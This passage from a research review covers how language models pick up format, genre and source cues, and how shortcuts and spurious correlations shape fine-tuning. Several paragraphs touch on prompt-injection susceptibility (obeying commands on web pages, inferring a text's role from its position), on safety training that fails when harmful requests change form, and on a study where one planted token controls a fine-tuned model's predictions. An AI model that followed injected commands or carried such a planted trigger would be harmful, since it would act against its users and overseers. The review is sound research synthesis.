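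Models trained on more code were better at arithmetic and at turning sentences into formal notation. One task was to rewrite "A hedgehog ate the cake" as a formula that identifies the hedgehog as the eater. But more code could also make models worse at tasks that depend on syntax or word forms, or that test knowledge of the world.

The gains make sense because the formal notation resembles code, so habits learned from code suit it. The losses might come from applying those habits to ordinary language. Where code replaced web text, though, a simpler explanation is that the models were trained on less prose, so they had less opportunity to learn facts and grammar. Petty and colleagues also found that code made performance vary more across tasks, while raising it on the tasks where the models did best.

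Training on a moderate amount of code seems to help even with prose. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled data on existing models and estimated that reasoning in natural language benefits most when code makes up 15–25% of pretraining. The exact range is uncertain because the models differ in many other ways, although an earlier experimental study arrived at 25%.

These benchmarks can't show whether training on code makes a model more likely to apply the habits of one kind of text to another. A model could score several points higher on reasoning and still treat a stray bracket in an email as the start of a program.

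### The same content in different formats

If a model sees a fact in only one format during training, it may recall the fact less well in other formats. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, measured this with strings of random tokens, which a model can reproduce only if it has memorised them. They placed 32 strings in Wikipedia text and 32 others in simple children's stories, 8,192 times each. After training, the model completed strings well in the kind of text where it had learned them and poorly in the other kind.

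They then put half of the strings from each kind of text into the other kind as well, and tested the model on the remaining half. The model also improved on these strings, although it had never seen them in the other kind of text. It had apparently learned the general rule that the surrounding style doesn't determine which string comes next. This is encouraging for format mixing, because it means a developer doesn't have to rewrite everything.

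The amount of rewriting was still large. Zhou and Zhang conclude that each rewritten string had to appear at least 2,048 times in the other kind of text, a quarter as often as in its own. At that level, the model typically gave each correct token of a story string in Wikipedia text a probability of 99.8%, which means it would complete a 500-token string without error only about a third of the time. If the string appeared equally often in both kinds of text, the model would complete it without error about 86% of the time, compared with over 99% in the string's original kind of text.

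Zhou and Zhang consider this much rewriting impractical and instead propose cutting the training data into overlapping windows of various lengths, from 8 to 1,024 tokens. Every string then fills at least half of some window, so there is little surrounding text whose style could become a cue. This worked better than rewriting in their tests. However, it suits self-contained facts better than behaviour that should depend on context, such as whether to obey a command on a web page.

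Random strings are also an extreme case. A well-known fact already appears on the web in encyclopedias, quizzes and conversations, so a model sees it in several formats without deliberate mixing. One format most often goes with one behaviour in post-training data. Klerings and colleagues tested format mixing there directly by rewriting safety examples in several grammatical forms, and the more varied sentence templates that Shaib and colleagues hope to study would be another test.

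Mixing formats in the training data removes only the associations that the developer thought to vary. For instance, training on examples with the system and user texts swapped did not stop a model from using a text's position to determine its role.

### Labels that name the source

Developers can also leave the text unchanged and label its source, for example with a web address. Users seldom supply such a label, so the model's behavior without one matters most.

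In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a model trained with web addresses on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. This required leaving the addresses out for the last tenth of training. A model that had addresses throughout came to depend on them, and without them it averaged only 50.3% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model and 56.7% for the model that finished training without addresses.

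The label also affected what the model did afterwards. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site before the questions, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about topic labels. It found that labels speed up training only if they are detailed. With detailed labels for topic and format, a model trained on 80 billion tokens slightly outperformed an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The earlier study that found topic labels useful used specific phrases such as "Technology leader biography", whereas the one that found them useless used 24 broad topics and 24 formats. The gains are small in absolute terms, about half a point to one point on an average of nine tests.

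Labels may also make a model slower to recognise a genre. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training with addresses improved the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, but only to 46.9% when it included none. In the artificial grammars of Higuchi and colleagues, full labels had left a model unable to finish five-token openings. A model trained with labels for three of the five levels of rules finished only 7% of these openings grammatically, but with ten tokens it did better than the unlabelled model, by 88% to 83%. Labels for just one level did almost no harm at five tokens.

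A model that needs more evidence to identify a genre might be less affected by a single misleading cue. It might also do worse on short prompts, which contain little evidence. None of these studies inserted a misleading cue, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

### Which of two cues a model learns

In some training data, two properties always occur together, so either would predict the right answer. This was true for the model that learned from Spanish code and English prose and then sorted new texts by language. That test was one of 1,326, which covered 37 properties of text, including formality, capital letters, refusals and false claims. In each test, the researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-1.7B on texts in which two properties occurred together, then gave it texts that had only one of them.

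They found that each property could have a single strength score, much like a chess rating:

preference for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two properties, and the preference is the average log-odds that the model sorts the new texts by A rather than B. When the researchers left out one pair and calculated the scores from the others, the scores predicted that pair's winner 92% of the time.

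Language was one of the strongest properties, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. So if the harmful requests in a safety dataset also share a conspicuous style, a model will tend to learn the style. This may be one reason safety examples written only as commands left models open to harmful requests in other forms.

Counterexamples helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. Only the share matters in the LaTeX calculation, because it assumes that the predictor has no information about a prompt except that it contains LaTeX. If the wording also shows whether a tool is needed, a model can predict every answer correctly from the wording, and each counterexample increases the penalty for relying on LaTeX. The developer might then need far fewer than 800 extra prompts.

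The researchers also added a third combination, such as Spanish prose, to the training data and tested the model on the fourth. The model then sorted by the intended property in 69% of the pairs, but it usually failed when the other property was much stronger. An AI system carried out most of this work under human direction. The researchers think the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right, and that at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong.

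The training method may also affect how strongly a model learns a shortcut. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-based methods, DPO and KTO. Either 10% or 90% of the examples in each training set had a misleading pattern. In one such pattern, the right answer to a mathematics problem was always between 1 and 5. The table shows average accuracy for three Llama models at both percentages.

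| Misleading pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Documents: good answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Documents: the answer comes late in the passage | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Documents: the right reply is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

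Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods do better in mathematics and supervised fine-tuning does better on questions about documents. But most of these gaps already existed at 10%, so they are weak evidence about resistance to shortcuts. The changes from 10% to 90% are better evidence. Supervised fine-tuning had the two largest falls but also the largest rise, and DPO's results barely changed.

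DPO may have been stable only because it changed the models less and so taught them fewer shortcuts. Its scores on documents were nearly the same whatever the pattern, and it made one pass through the data in small steps, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes in larger steps.

### Whether larger models separate genres better

A larger model might show less interference between genres because it has more room to store each genre's conventions separately. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *The Magic Correlations*. They pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. In the smaller models, mixtures that improved one benchmark often worsened related ones, while in the larger models, related benchmarks tended to improve together. This is limited evidence of a trend, since the study covered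 only nine mixtures and two model sizes, both small.

Where the training data makes a cue useful, using a larger model seems to help much less. In Siboni and Rostami's experiments, critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The overall pattern of help and harm was also similar across sizes, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 between the largest model and the others.

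Mateos Salles (2026) reached a similar conclusion in the thesis *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* by inserting an irrelevant item, such as a date or an HTML tag, into training texts that shared one label. A single planted token was enough to control the fine-tuned model's predictions, and neither a larger model nor longer training prevented this. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Larger matrices made the models rely more on the planted token when the texts contained little of it, and less when they contained a lot.

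In the "no answer" test, the largest model did worst after supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 47% to 7% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 48% to 13% for the 8-billion model, and from 44% to 12% for the 3-billion model. With DPO, the largest model hardly changed. Shuieh and colleagues call their results on size inconclusive.

These results are compatible if size mainly reduces competition for space inside the network. A larger model can keep two genres apart when the training data shows how they differ. But when a cue predicts the answer in that data, training rewards a larger model just as much for learning the cue.

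Model size may also change which property a model learns most easily. When the study of 37 properties repeated part of its work on a model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related properties became stronger in fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all. Naming the intended property in the prompt also worked well at that size, even for lying.
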